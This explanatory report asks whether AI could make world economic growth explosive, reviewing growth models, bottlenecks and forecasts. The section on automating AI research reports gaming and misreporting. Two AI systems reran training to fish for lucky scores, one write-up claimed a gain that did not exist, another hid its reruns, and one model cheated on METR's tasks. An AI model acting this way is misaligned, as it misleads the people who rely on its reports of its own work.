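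Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling sharply. AI systems could also become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. An experiment could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and deadline, and measure when additional agents stop helping. Nobody has yet measured p this way, and the timing of an explosion may depend on it as much as on r.

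### How much of the research can AI do?

AI can now complete much longer tasks than it could a year or two ago. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, faster than METR's 2019 to 2025 average of 196 days. Cunningham and colleagues cite test results from Anthropic and OpenAI that are more mixed. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they have low success rates on complex debugging problems.

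In Tadepalli's model, knowing exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether software progress alone would become explosive, because efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Time horizons have also become hard to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Some models cheat, too. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and development.

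An AI system that can complete a long task may still be unable to come up with a new idea and make it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that covers this whole process. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, without internet access, to invent a better way of training language models after their initial training. It compared their methods with a recent one devised by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper describing the human researchers' method.

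Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Both systems also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. The transcript of Fable 5's work described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its repeated runs.

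The misleading write-ups matter for the growth models as well as for trust. If people have to check every result, checking is a research task that AI has not automated, and the number of people available to check limits how much the automated workforce can contribute.

Newer models did better, but their improvement is less interesting because GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the human researchers' paper. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding their method, but still did not match the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. AI therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. However, the test compared AI with only one human method, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

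METR's results and Epoch AI's are compatible if AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models automatically on right and wrong answers. Much of the work of making software more efficient can be checked this way, so AI may speed up that part of the loop well before it can choose good research questions. AI has made some progress on choosing questions too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

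## What could stop growth from exploding even with very capable AI?

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, so it could become excellent at many tasks while people still have to do the rest. This unevenness hardly matters in most of the models described so far, because they use the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough of one input makes up for a shortage of any other. But in practice some tasks may be bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit everything that depends on them.

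### When half the tasks become free

Suppose the work of an economy falls into two halves that cost the same. AI can improve the first half, such as programming, design and paperwork, but not the second, such as building, nursing and repairs. Let a and b be the amounts of each kind of work, both 1 at the start, and let total output be

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Output also starts at 1. If AI doubles a, output rises to 1.33. A tenfold increase in a raises output to 1.82, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 1.998. Even if the first half of the work becomes unlimited, output only doubles, because the second half has not improved.

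How tight this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε here. If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about ε% more of it relative to the other. The general formula is

Y = [½ × a^((ε−1)/ε) + ½ × b^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The example uses ε = ½. The formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form as ε approaches 1. The table shows total output when only the first half improves.

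| Increase in the first half (a) | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.35 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The columns barely differ for a doubling but are far apart for much larger improvements. After a tenfold improvement, the first half's share of spending falls from 50% to 9% if the elasticity ε is 0.5, and rises to 76% if ε is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, and the tasks AI does badly make up a growing share of the economy. When it is above 1, AI takes over most of the economy and the other tasks stop mattering.

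Economists call the first pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Charles Jones of Stanford, who developed the semi-endogenous model, and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University have both applied it to AI. In a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones gives the example of a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Agriculture has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of per cent because food became so cheap. Computing is similar. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that a phone has 100 million times as many transistors as a person could carry in the early 1970s, yet information technology still earns only a few per cent of US income.

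These examples suggest an elasticity below 1, but its exact value matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if tasks with a share f of spending become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1−f))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2% of US output, so free software would raise output by about 2% if ε is 0.5. Cognitive work that people could do from a computer earns perhaps a third of income. Making all of it free would raise output by about 19% if ε is 0.3 and by 50% if ε is 0.5, and would more than triple it if ε is 0.75. In the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones counts cognitive work as half of all inputs and still finds a gain of only 19% (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). The formula gives that result if ε is 0.2.

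Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that output would quadruple under a standard elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) of two thirds. Both results follow from the formula, but Jones's requires an ε of about 0.37. A fourfold increase allows about five years of growth at 30% a year, while a 50% increase allows less than two.

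These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If the workers and machines from the free half moved to the other half, that half's output would double, and so would each total. Total output would then rise 2.7-fold if ε is 0.3 and fourfold if ε is 0.5. This larger gain would take years, because an accountant can't become a nurse overnight, but it is probably the better guide to the long run.

### Automation that never quite finishes

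If AI keeps taking over more tasks, rather than a fixed set, growth can continue, but it may not accelerate. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (first circulated in 2017) that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their task model, growth can stay steady even as machines take over nearly every task.

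Suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do. The same workers can then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the output of the scarcest part of the economy. In the long run, income per person grows by 1/(1−ε) per cent a year, where ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If ε is 0.5, growth is 2%. After 70 years people do only half as many tasks as before, and after 230 years a tenth as many, but growth is still 2%. Growth speeds up in this economy only if machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or take over all of them.

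To estimate how fast machines have taken over human tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate when each was automated, a procedure they call heroic. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. On their central assumptions, if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. Automation helped mainly by letting people use fast-improving machines for more tasks in place of slow-improving human work.

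In their model of the future, ideas speed up automation and automation speeds up research, with an ε of 0.3. They simulate two economies, one in which AI continues the pattern of private business and one in which every machine improves as fast as computers have.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on workers, per task | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
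| Early growth | 2% a year | 4.2% a year, then over 6% by 2030 |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do everything | Explodes, but only after many decades | Output infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Falls eventually towards 0.5% a year | Falls eventually towards 0.5% a year |

In the first economy, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97% of them. The second economy does explode, but its output takes nearly 40 years to become infinite. Under the one-variable law, with the same strength of feedback and starting growth, this would take 23 years. The delay comes from weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest.

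These numbers come from a preliminary version dated March 2026. In Jones's talk that May, the faster simulation reached 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. The slower simulation is also very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates. Its feedback strength is 0.95, just below the value of 1 at which growth explodes, and its growth approaches 19% a year in the very long run. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, halving the measured pace of automation would reduce the feedback to about 0.57 and long-run growth to little more than 1%. Raising the pace from 1.7% to 2% would eventually make growth explode. The slow acceleration over the next few decades is therefore much better supported than any long-run rate.

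*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but expects faster growth than they do, reaching at least 30% by 2040. It argues that general-purpose robots will match human workers around 2030, after which a low elasticity of substitution between tasks no longer protects human labour. Jones and Tonetti's equations support the second half of that argument, since growth explodes once no task requires humans. The disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the long tail of awkward jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A century of data suggests that machines take over such tasks slowly, but almost none of it describes machines that could learn new tasks by themselves.

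### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is a series of tasks, and machines already do some of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI improved. The speedup depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε). His main examples set ε to ½, the same value as in Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

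About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But they include telescopes, centrifuges and buildings as well as computers. If AI improved only half of them, research would speed up by just 44%, however intelligent the AI was. (The multiples are larger than Jones and Tonetti's because the laboratory spends the money it saves on its other tasks.)

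AI that takes over human tasks makes much more difference. The next table assumes that machines initially do half of all research tasks.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of research if AI is infinitely good at them |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks in research to speed it up tenfold. If it takes over 80%, machines only have to become about ten times as productive on average, which is far short of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this calculation, it could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the field's human tasks had to happen outside a computer.

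The result is less restrictive for research on AI itself. Jones notes that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. He describes a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the whole economy.

The best evidence for an ε near ½ in research is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who found complementary inputs in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields they examined. But they measured how the contributions of different people combine in a team, and AI and people may not combine in the same way. There is now some direct evidence on this from software.

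### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

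The gains from AI coding tools shrank on the way to a finished product. MIT Sloan reports that developers produced 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In a simple two-task model, that elasticity fits a 30% rise in releases if coding is about 57% of the work. Unlimited code would then raise releases by only about 33%, so most of the possible gain from faster coding would already have happened.

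This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one task can have a small effect on output while other tasks stay slow. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because saved changes are a poor measure of useful work and an agent may save more often. The study also doesn't show how long the bottleneck will last. People still decide what to build, review the code and test it, but companies are trying to automate those tasks too, and teams designed around AI may need less of this work. The lack of extra app use is a different kind of limit, because users have only so many hours in a day and automating code review would not give them more.

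### Limits on speed and limits on size

Some obstacles limit how fast output can grow, and others limit how large it can become. If a power station takes several years to build, the construction time limits the growth rate, but output can keep growing forever. If an essential material runs out, output has a maximum, though the economy may approach it very quickly.

The difference matters because "explosive" describes how fast output grows. Suppose an essential input initially earns 5% of income and its supply is fixed, while all other inputs grow at 30% a year. If ε is 0.5, output can never rise more than 20-fold. But output growth takes 11 years to fall to 15% a year, and by then output is ten times its original level. This economy would therefore have explosive growth for several years despite the limit. An economy that could never grow faster than 5% a year would have no explosion, though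 its output could still rise 20-fold in 61 years.

Benjamin Jones doubted 30% annual growth mainly because the total increase would be so large. Sustained for 25 years, it would make people roughly a thousand times richer, while the average American today is only about 100 times above the starvation threshold. He found perhaps a decade of such growth more plausible.

Davidson answered that even a 100-fold increase would not require new kinds of goods. Average output per person worldwide is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume more than $1 million worth. If AI gave everyone that standard of living within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. But some of what the rich buy is scarce by nature, such as a house in a particular place or other people's time. Jones also points out that most countries are poor because they don't use technology that already exists, often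 because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he sees no argument that AI would solve these problems. Davidson thinks AI could at least supply the skilled labour these countries lack.

### Land, energy and materials

AI cannot create land or minerals, and Conversable Economist lists them among the limits that will remain however good AI becomes. The share of income that goes to land and minerals is now too small to stop growth from accelerating, but it could rise, as in the example of the 5% input.

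Finite resources mainly limit how large the economy can get, and for energy that limit is distant. If energy use grew in step with output, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface after about 32 years of growth at 30% a year, or about 290 years at 3%. People would run into trouble well before then, since they can't cover every field and ocean with solar panels, although they might also learn to produce more with less energy. Either way, there is room for a decade or two of explosive growth. The more immediate difficulty is building power stations quickly enough.

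### The time that experiments and construction need

Benjamin Jones doubts that an economy could replace its equipment fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The move from horses to aircraft required airports, suppliers and trained crews, and the next comparable change would need at least as much. More machines would not always help. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't shorten commutes and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires inventing a new kind of vehicle.

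The time experiments take could also limit growth. Any set of facts fits many theories, so at some point a researcher has to run an experiment to choose between them. If an AI system needs a larger particle accelerator to test its ideas, it will have to wait for one to be built. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also expect experiments and clinical trials to hold back gains from faster design. If a drug takes five years to design and five to test, designing it instantly only halves the total time.

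Davidson replies that much of the economy can grow before it needs new buildings. AI systems could provide expert medical advice, teaching or legal help through existing devices, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. This might produce a burst of growth, but by the earlier formula the burst would end once such services became abundant. A longer explosion would depend on construction. Binder's doubling times for electricity generation, four years at first and then two, amount to growth of 19% and then 41% a year. If Binder is right, construction would delay explosive growth by several years but not prevent it. The effect of experiments is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many could be replaced by better theories and simulations.

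### Regulation and resistance

Pilots, doctors and lawyers would lose from full automation, and so would the owners of equipment that AI makes obsolete. Benjamin Jones expects them to fight it, and notes that governments already struggle with the job losses from ordinary growth. Regulation could also preserve bottlenecks that technology would otherwise remove, for instance by requiring a human judge. Most growth models leave this out. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, includes complementary tasks and fixed inputs but not rules that restrict automation.

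Davidson suggests that AI might do most of the work while a qualified person signs off on it. He also argues that regulation can only delay an explosion, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others. But the delay could be long. If a region with 1% of world output grew at 30% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, the region would need about 20 years to reach half of world output, and world output would still be growing at only about 16% a year. The region would also have to buy materials and chips from countries that might refuse to sell them. Regulation could therefore slow growth for decades if the large economies adopted it together, but their governments would have to keep turning down a rapidly growing advantage.

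### Demand for human work

Customers may still want a person to do some kinds of work. Hammond gives the example of baristas, and Charles Jones adds art, music and sport. Human time is in fixed supply, so this demand acts like demand for a scarce resource, but it could account for a much larger share of spending. Suppose people spend 30% of their income on things they want from other people, everything else grows at 30% a year, and ε is again 0.5. Growth then falls to 15% a year after about three years, when output is two thirds higher than at the start. Output can never exceed about 3.3 times its starting level.

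New goods could weaken this limit. Davidson asks how much people would pay for treatments that let them live for a thousand years. Spending on such treatments would leave less for concerts and coffee. He also distinguishes growth in human consumption from growth in an economy that includes consumption by AI systems and robots. New machines count as investment in GWP, so if their owners reinvested most of their income, GWP could keep growing explosively long after growth in human consumption had slowed.

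## Should forecasts of explosive growth rest on these models?

The most precise forecast from these models uses Roodman's one-variable law, which he fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE. Davidson used the fitted law to calculate when growth in gross world product would first exceed 30% a year. The median date was 2043, with an 80% chance of a date between 2034 and 2065. The law predicts infinite output only four years later, at the median.

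The range is narrow because it assumes that the law is right. On the same assumption, Roodman calculates a probability of about 10^−69 that output never becomes infinite. Nobody could be that sure of anything about the economy, so a forecaster can't adopt the model's probabilities as they stand.

### From growth to a date for AI

In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the fitted law to estimate a date for transformative AI (TAI). Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined TAI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, so that world output would more than double within four years of the software's development.

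Kokotajlo used a ruler to estimate when transformative AI would arrive from Roodman's graph of possible futures. On the median path, output reaches ten times its 2019 level around 2040 and doubles between 2037 and 2040, so transformative AI would arrive in about 2037. From the faster paths, he estimated a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027.

He also advised against using these dates. He thought forecasts based on evidence about AI itself were better because they use more relevant information, but that Roodman's model was still useful for answering the claim that such a change would be unprecedented. He also noticed that the predicted date of the singularity keeps moving later as new data arrive. Kokotajlo suggested moving the median well beyond 2037 and widening the range, since growth could stay slow for a long time or speed up at any moment.

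### Starting from the actual growth rate

Davidson's main criticism explains much of this slippage. Roodman's model predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, so it predicted 7% for 2020, about twice the recent rate. It treats the shortfall of earlier decades as chance, with no effect on future growth.

This error has a large effect on the date. Under the law, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by B every year, so the time growth takes to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

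(1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / B

The table uses Roodman's B of 0.55 and a g₁ of 30%. The last column gives medians from versions of the model that include random pushes. The first median is the original forecast, and the others come from Davidson's adjustments.

| Growth in 2020 | Years until growth reaches 30% | Date by the formula | Median with random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | About 2075 |
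| 3% | 55 | 2075 | – |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Under the law, the growth rate takes 65 years to rise from 2% to 7% but only 18 years to rise from 7% to about 24%, though both are roughly 3.5-fold increases. Growth accelerates more slowly when it is low, so a forecast that starts at 7% leaves out the slowest part of the acceleration.

The 2% in the last row is roughly the growth rate of the leading economies. The law describes world output, so 3% or 3.5% is a fairer starting point. Starting there puts explosive growth in the last third of the century.

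Davidson also built a separate model that starts from the current growth rate and projects it forward using past changes in growth. He divided history into periods in which output rose by 60% and calculated how much faster or slower growth was in each period than in the one before. The model applies one of these changes, chosen at random, to today's growth rate, then repeats the process for each further 60% rise in output. Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled, so growth in the model usually accelerates too.

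Its median date for explosive growth is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Giving recent changes more weight than ancient ones moves the median to 2093. That version gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson thinks the model probably overcorrects, because one slow period lowers growth in every later period by the same proportion. He expects some return towards the older trend, so he thinks more realistic dates lie between Roodman's forecast and his own.

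The wide range is more informative than the median, which depends on choices that the data can't settle. Davidson's preferred weights give changes in growth around 1820 about half as much influence as those around 2000. Discounting old data more steeply, so that 1820 has about a quarter of the influence, delays the median by 46 years. The same discount delays it by only 19 years if each period covers a doubling of output instead of a 60% rise. Davidson rejects such steep discounts because they make a forecast for a century depend almost entirely on the last 50 years.

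The form of the model matters even more. Davidson measures each change in growth as a ratio, so a past rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as a doubling, and an equivalent change today would take growth from 3% to 6%. He could have measured it as a difference, which would take growth only from 3% to 3.1%. He acknowledges that this alternative would greatly delay explosive growth, and justifies the ratio by its similarity to Roodman's law. The adjusted forecast therefore isn't independent evidence that growth accelerates in the way the law describes.

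Davidson also refitted Roodman's original model to shorter stretches of history. The refitted model puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above one half if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not if they start in 1600 or later. The forecast therefore depends on some of the medieval figures, but not on the oldest and least reliable ones.

### World growth since 2020

Roodman's data end in 2019, so growth in later years is a small test of the forecasts. World output fell by 2.7% in 2020, rose by 6.7% in 2021, and grew by 3.8%, 3.3% and 3.4% in the next three years, according to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's October forecast, described in *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (Associated Press, 2026), puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026.

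The next table compares these figures with the law, leaving out random pushes.

| | Growth in 2026 | Total growth, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law, starting at 7% in 2019 | 9.6% | 77% |
| Law, starting at 3% in 2019 | 3.4% | 25% |
| IMF figures | 3.1% | 23% |

The original forecast has done badly, and the pandemic is not the main reason. Growth averaged 3.4% a year from 2022 to 2026, while the law implied at least 8%. The model's median predictions were also too high before the pandemic. Davidson reports that GWP in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 always fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions.

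The version that starts at 3% fits much better, but so does constant 3% growth, which gives total growth of 23% over the seven years. The two predictions are too close for these data to separate them. By 2050, growth under the accelerating version would be about 6%, so another two decades of data would be a much better test.

Davidson also compared the recent slowdown with earlier ones, counting any period in which growth fails to rise as a slowdown. Growth was weak from 200 BCE to 1000 CE and again from 1200 to 1400, and acceleration resumed both times. The current slowdown began only around 1970, but world output grew 5.4-fold between then and 2020, compared with 1.7-fold in the first earlier slowdown and not at all in the second. If the size of the economy drives growth, a slowdown's length should be measured by how much output grows during it, and by that measure the recent one is the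 longest. In the leading economies, the slowdown has lasted about 120 years, during which output rose 10- to 15-fold. The earlier recoveries are therefore weak evidence that acceleration will resume by itself.

AI does appear in the recent figures, mainly as spending. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF slightly raised its forecast for 2026 because investment in AI was offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East. Building a data centre adds to GWP just as building a hotel does. The feedback in the growth models begins only when the machines in the data centre do work that raises output further. The IMF's April tables show projected world growth of 3.1% in 2031, so its forecasters did not expect a large effect from this feedback within five years.

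### Why the law cannot date AI

Even with the starting rate corrected, the law has a deeper problem, because it assumes that more output leads to more labour. The demographic transition broke that link, and AI might restore it. The law therefore applies only once AI can replace workers. It cannot be used to predict when that will happen, because doing so would assume that labour already responds to output today.

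Suppose AI becomes able to do nearly all human work in 2060. If growth is still 3% at that point and follows the law with B at 0.55 from then on, it reaches 30% around 2115. If cheap machines immediately raise growth to 10% and it then follows the same law, it reaches 30% around 2072. The forecast depends on when such AI arrives and how much it raises growth at first, and fitting the law to world output since 10,000 BCE doesn't provide either number.

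History may not supply the right B either. The 0.55 comes from a past in which more food led to more people, while institutions and education also changed. Growth in an AI economy would depend on how cheaply people can build and run machines, and how much the machines improve. With the measured returns to research and fixed factors at 10%, the earlier calculations gave a B between 0.13 and 0.18 for a fully automated economy. Growth would then take 37 to 51 years to rise from 10% to 30%, compared with 12 years if B is 0.55. Better returns to research in software and chips could shorten this considerably, but they would be evidence about AI rather than ancient growth.

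The one-variable law doesn't include population, as a defender of the forecast could point out. Roodman's four-input system can accelerate while population stays constant, but not with the returns to research measured in the US. Davidson considers the original forecast more informative about a different question, namely how fast the world might grow if its population were as large as its output could support.

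Kokotajlo makes a related point in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He compares using growth to predict AI with using global temperature trends to predict fossil fuel use, because faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI. Temperature gives some information about past emissions, but studying power stations and cars would be a better way to predict the next decade's fuel use.

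If companies need several years to put a new technology to use, growth of 3% today doesn't show that very capable AI is far away, which also weakens a common reason for scepticism. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which research accelerates so much during this delay that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period near 30%. He also argues that AI could change who holds power before it changes growth, as European empires took control of much of the world before 1700, when world growth was still slow. The growth record is thus poor evidence that very capable AI is either near or far away, although a delay of decades would be harder to explain than one of a few years.

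### What remains of the historical argument?

Roodman's defence of the exercise holds even if the law gives the wrong date. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that experts forecast better when they combine an inside view, based on the details of a case, with an outside view, based on how often similar things have happened. The inside view of the world economy is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. The outside view is that growth has increased greatly before.

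Roodman says the outside view need not outweigh the inside one. He suggests taking the infinity as "directional", meaning that output may still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI. The same instability could instead lead to collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, a claim far easier to defend than a median date of 2047.

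It is hard to estimate a base rate for growth accelerations from history because there is only one world economy. Roodman mentions two marked accelerations, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If such events are equally likely in every year, two in 12,000 years imply about a 1% chance of another before 2100. If they are instead equally likely in every doubling of output, the chance is about one third, because world output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE and would double about three more times by 2100 at 3% growth. The second calculation assumes that new ways of growing emerge sooner in a larger economy. That is the scale effect, so the base rate can't be used to establish whether the effect is real.

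A third acceleration also might not become explosive by 2100. Davidson acknowledges that reaching 30% annual growth this century would require a faster tenfold increase in the growth rate than any in the past. He replies that each earlier tenfold increase was also faster than the one before, so someone in 1700 would have been wrong to expect the next one to take thousands of years. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the past pace as a limit, but it gives a reason to expect the next increase soon only if we assume that the intervals will keep getting shorter, a pattern based on just two intervals.

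Davidson's most cautious argument, which he calls the ignorance story, uses no growth model. Economists don't know for certain why growth rose so much, or why it has since been steady in the richest countries, so they should not be confident that it will never rise again. In 1750, growth had never been above about 0.3%, so anyone who assumed that it would stay within its past range would have ruled out the 3% that came later. To rule out explosive growth now, one would have to reject every theory that makes it plausible, or be sure that the necessary AI will not arrive in time.

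This argument is a good reason to reject a probability of explosive growth close to zero, but it doesn't show whether the probability is 5% or 50%. Because we understand the causes of growth poorly, we also can't rule out a long slowdown, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible unless AI prevents it. He gives the recent record more weight in forecasts of the near future and the longer record more weight in distant ones. That seems sensible because nearly every theory described so far allows for a few more years of ordinary growth.

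### Davidson's probability for this century

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI then causes explosive growth. These figures are lower limits, and elsewhere in the same work he gives his actual estimate of the overall chance as about 30%. He also estimates a roughly 60% chance of explosive growth once the AI exists, so an overall chance of 30% would imply about a 50% chance that the AI arrives in time.

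The first number comes from evidence about AI, which avoids the circularity. Davidson cites a survey of AI researchers whose average answers gave a 30% or a 60% chance of full automation by 2080, depending on the question's wording. Cotra's forecast, based on the computation that a human brain seems to perform, gave about 70% by the same year. Davidson's own estimate, based on comparisons with other technologies, was 15%. The growth models affect only the second number, the chance of an explosion if the AI exists.

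These estimates date from 2021 or earlier, and many researchers have since moved their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. A similar survey a year before gave 2060. If one accepts the newer date, the chance that the AI arrives by 2100 should be well above 50%. Multiplying even 50% by one third gives about 17%, and multiplying it by 60% gives 30%.

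Such forecasts are also unsettled, as the 13-year shift in a single year shows. The researchers have no track record in predicting human-level AI, and different wordings of the same question produce very different answers. People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it. Still, a forecaster needs some basis for the date, and evidence about what AI can do is more relevant than estimates of ancient Egypt's economic output.

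### Looking for early signs

If explosive growth were close, some signs should appear before GWP takes off. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for such signs, using US data on wages, productivity, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Davidson reports that five tests suggested the economy was not moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that extending the trends would put the explosion around 2100.

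Nordhaus applied three of the tests to information technology separately. The results were slightly more favourable to explosive growth, but none pointed to it within a few decades. One test, based on information technology's share of all capital, implied that explosive growth was more than a century away.

The data for these tests end in 2014, before any of the AI systems that people now use for programming or research existed. But the more recent evidence described earlier, on capital's share of income and how easily machines replace workers, has not changed the conclusion much.

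How reassuring this is depends on how much warning the signs would give. Suppose a sector makes up 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 3%. At first it adds less than a third of a percentage point to total growth. Total growth reaches about 4% after six years and about 10% after 15. Such a sector would be easy to see long before it dominated the economy, but economy-wide statistics might give only about a decade's warning.

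Fast growth in a small sector is also common and usually ends. Davidson mentions a forecast that the market for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would grow by 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. Many small markets have grown that quickly without affecting GWP. AI might be different because of the range of work it could eventually do, which sales figures don't measure. Nordhaus's results led Davidson to lower his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but they hardly changed his view of 2050 to 2100. This seems about right, since the tests look for trends that build up gradually.

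### What do economists expect?

Economists who forecast growth over many decades have mostly expected it to stay near its recent rate. Davidson discusses a 2018 study in which Peter Christensen and colleagues asked experts to forecast the average annual growth of world output per person until 2100. The combined forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert gave less than a 10% chance to an average above 6%.

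Davidson takes this as the strongest evidence against explosive growth from conventional forecasting, but he has several reservations. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They saw growth data only from 1900 onwards, and nobody asked them about advanced AI or about growth of 30%. An expert could also have expected a decade of explosive growth at the end of the century and still given an average within the survey's range. If growth were 2% a year for 80 years and then 30% for ten, the average would be just under 5%.

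Forecasts that account for AI are much further apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses growth rates from published scenarios in its simulations. In the lowest scenario, based on work by Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 1.25% to output over ten years, or 0.12% a year. In a Goldman Sachs scenario, it adds 7% over ten years. Another scenario raises annual growth from about 2% to 18%, and the highest follows a suggestion by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that growth could reach 30% or more by the end of this decade.

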